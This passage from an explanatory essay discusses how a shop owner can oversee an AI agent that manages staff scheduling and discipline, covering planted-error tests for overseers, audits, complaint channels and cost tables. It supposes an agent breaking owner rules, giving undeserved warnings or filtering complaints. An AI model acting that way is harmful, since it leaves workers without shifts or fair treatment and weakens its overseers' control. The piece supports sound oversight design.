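| Arrangement | Undeserved dismissals stopped |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 |
| Two independent reviewers | 48 |
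| One reviewer who also speaks to the worker | 64 |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that the conversation brings out the missing fact in 30 of the 50 cases, and that the reviewer acts on it in 80 per cent of those. With these invented numbers, an owner who can add only one step should choose the conversation.

At Andon Market, the second reviewer could have been someone who had not helped steer Luna's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest additional review for consequential actions and regular rotation of overseers. Rotation brings in someone less tired, but that person may not know the staff or what the agent promised them.

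### Planted errors

An owner can test an overseer by adding deliberate errors to the decisions she reviews. If she approves one, the scaffold has to stop it before it reaches a worker. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the overseer.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a similar test at the *BMJ*. They inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 of the journal's reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, but it made little difference. The reviewers had relevant knowledge and plenty of time, so an overseer who finds only a third of planted errors isn't necessarily lazy.

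Good errors for testing reviewers are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that the models quickly found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. To test overseers in a shop, someone could take an old warning and remove the message in which the agent had allowed the worker to come in late. A careful overseer should notice that nobody had asked the worker for an explanation.

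In a shop with three employees, the overseer would recognise a test about an invented worker, but a test about a real one could give her a false impression of that person. She should therefore learn it was a test as soon as she has decided. Staff should also know that such tests happen.

Planted errors can also serve as practice. In visual search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Ten planted errors in one training session might therefore improve an overseer's attention more than ten spread over a month. Measuring how attentive she normally is still requires mixing errors into her ordinary work.

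### Audits of approvals as well as refusals

Workers tend to complain when an agent refuses their requests, so people hear about refusals even without an audit. Workers seldom complain when it approves a day off, even if that leaves a colleague alone in the shop. Audits should therefore include a random sample of approvals.

Andon Market says in a blog post under Luna's name that the agent makes "dozens of decisions daily". An auditor could choose five approvals, three refusals and two days of clock-in records to review each week. The clock-in records would reveal omissions, such as a warning the agent didn't give.

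An audit is more useful if the reviewer also uses it to revise the rules for the following month. Baum and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle in which a person sets rules and conditions for escalation, the agent acts, and the person inspects the results and revises the rules. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which needs a different fix. If an agent approves leave that forces a shop to close, perhaps the owner never made a rule about closures, the rule didn't reach the agent in a usable form, the agent broke it, or nobody spotted the breach in the log.

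A business that buys its AI manager from a supplier may not have the records for such an audit. Passi and Singh advise buyers to require access to logs and independent assessment as conditions of using the agent. They would also count as an incident any case where an agent reaches an acceptable result by a bad method.

### A way for workers to reach a person

People who see the results of an agent's work find problems that automated tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that in one AI agent system, such people caught about 70 per cent of 22 incidents, while tests and checks caught almost none of the failures that looked plausible. Those incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The developers then built a program that checks daily for known kinds of failure, but in an offline test it recognised none of four incidents it had not seen before.

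It is mostly workers who see the results of an agent's decisions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct line from an AI system's users to its overseers in its general model of oversight. For workers, this could be the overseer's phone number on the staffroom wall and an email inbox that the agent can't read. Someone should reply within a day and be able to suspend a decision while looking into it.

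A complaint that passes through the agent may arrive late, softened or not at all. Workers may also say less if they know their manager will read what they write. Ditz and colleagues warn that any oversight system gives attackers new ways in, so the overseer should confirm a request by calling back on a known number before changing someone's shifts or pay.

A complaint channel only helps workers who know that something has happened and feel safe reporting it. If the overseer rejects a complaint, someone else should decide the appeal so that she does not judge her own decision.

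### A month with 99 per cent approval

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 decisions in a month, including ten errors planted to test her. She approves 990, an approval rate of 99 per cent. The ten she rejects include three of the planted errors, so her catch rate is 30 per cent.

The other seven rejected decisions were real, and an auditor finds that the agent was wrong in four and right in three. If the overseer catches real errors as often as planted ones, those four are about 30 per cent of the agent's real errors, so the agent made about 13 and about nine reached workers.

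Ten tests give only a rough estimate. Her true rate of catching errors could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent, so the number of errors that reached workers could be as low as two or higher than 50. If she caught 30 of 100 planted errors over ten months, the range would narrow to about 21 to 40 per cent.

The approval rate reveals none of this. Here are three overseers who each approve 990 of 1,000 decisions, this time without planted errors:

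| Overseer | Bad decisions by the agent | Bad decisions rejected | Good decisions rejected | Bad decisions that reach workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ana makes no mistakes, Ben misses nine in ten errors, and Cleo's decisions are worse than approving everything would be. An owner needs other measures to tell the three reviewers apart.

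| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations overturned | Count rejections of bad and good recommendations separately | A low share may mean a good agent or a careless overseer |
| Share of planted errors caught | Include errors of different kinds and difficulty | Easy errors produce a high score |
| Time from harm to correction | Start when the decision first affects the worker | Harm that nobody discovers is left out |
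| Share of workers' appeals upheld | Have someone new decide each appeal | Workers may be afraid to appeal |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes "corrective" from "detrimental" overrides, as in the table's first row. If the overseer records her own judgement first, the owner can also calculate how often she keeps a correct answer when the agent gives a wrong one, a measure used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

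The measured delay in correcting a decision depends on when counting starts. If an agent wrongly takes away a shift on 3 May, the worker complains on 20 May and the overseer restores her pay the next day, the correction takes 18 days, but an owner who starts counting at the complaint would record one day.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether overseers look for more evidence when more is at stake. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to any measure used to judge them. For example, an overseer judged on reviewing time could leave a file open without reading it.

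### Whether review cancels the saving

One objection is that an owner who pays for all this review might as well hire a human manager. Passi and Singh accept part of this objection, as do Baum and colleagues, because an agent loses much of its practical value if people have to review every action.

As an invented example, suppose a human manager spends 20 hours a week on staff matters at $35 an hour, a cost of $700. An AI manager takes over and makes 150 decisions a week. An overseer who costs $50 an hour could review them in either of two ways:

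| Work | Selective review | Review of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5 serious cases at 15 minutes each, and 10 audits at 3 minutes each | 150 decisions at 10 minutes each |
| Conversations, workers' calls and planted errors | 2.5 hours | None |
| Total time | 4.25 hours | 25 hours |
| Cost | $212.50 | $1,250 |

Selective review saves about $490 before the cost of the software, while reviewing everything costs more than the human manager did. The saving would be smaller in a week with a dismissal. It would also be smaller in a shop with three employees, because a human manager there might spend only five hours a week on staff, and someone would still have to prepare the tests and answer the phone.

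At present, there may be little saving for human review to erase. Andon Labs made no meaningful profit with its vending agents, and Andon Market has yet to turn a profit, according to NDTV. These results don't show how much a cheaper or more capable agent could save. But if an AI manager saves money only because nobody checks its decisions, the saving comes partly at the expense of workers, who lose shifts and get warnings they don't deserve.

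### Decisions that stay with human managers

An owner could instead keep some decisions away from the agent. The agent might collect attendance records and book a meeting, but a human manager would decide whether to dismiss someone and would receive no recommendation from the agent, so it cannot sway the decision. The worker also knows who made the decision and can ask that person for reasons.

Human managers are not always better judges, however. They can hold a grudge or favour a friend. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas or statistical rules, and found the latter about 10 per cent more accurate on average. But those studies checked predictions against known outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, and no later outcome settles whether a worker deserved another chance. A language model that responds to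 hints also isn't a fixed formula.

Keeping a decision with a person makes most sense when it is rare, hard to reverse and dependent on facts that the agent's records may lack. Dismissals, formal discipline and disputes over sick leave fit this description well, but most rota changes don't. If a shop dismisses one person a year and a manager spends five hours on the case, the manager's time costs $175 at the wage in the example, which is a small amount for a decision that can take away someone's income.

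At Andon Labs, where people already carry out dismissals, the main change would be that they form their own view before Luna gives one.

A manager who handles only dismissals may know little about the shop or its staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A manager could draw up the rota by hand one week in four and spend a day on the shop floor. This would help her notice when someone is late because the first bus arrives at ten past ten.
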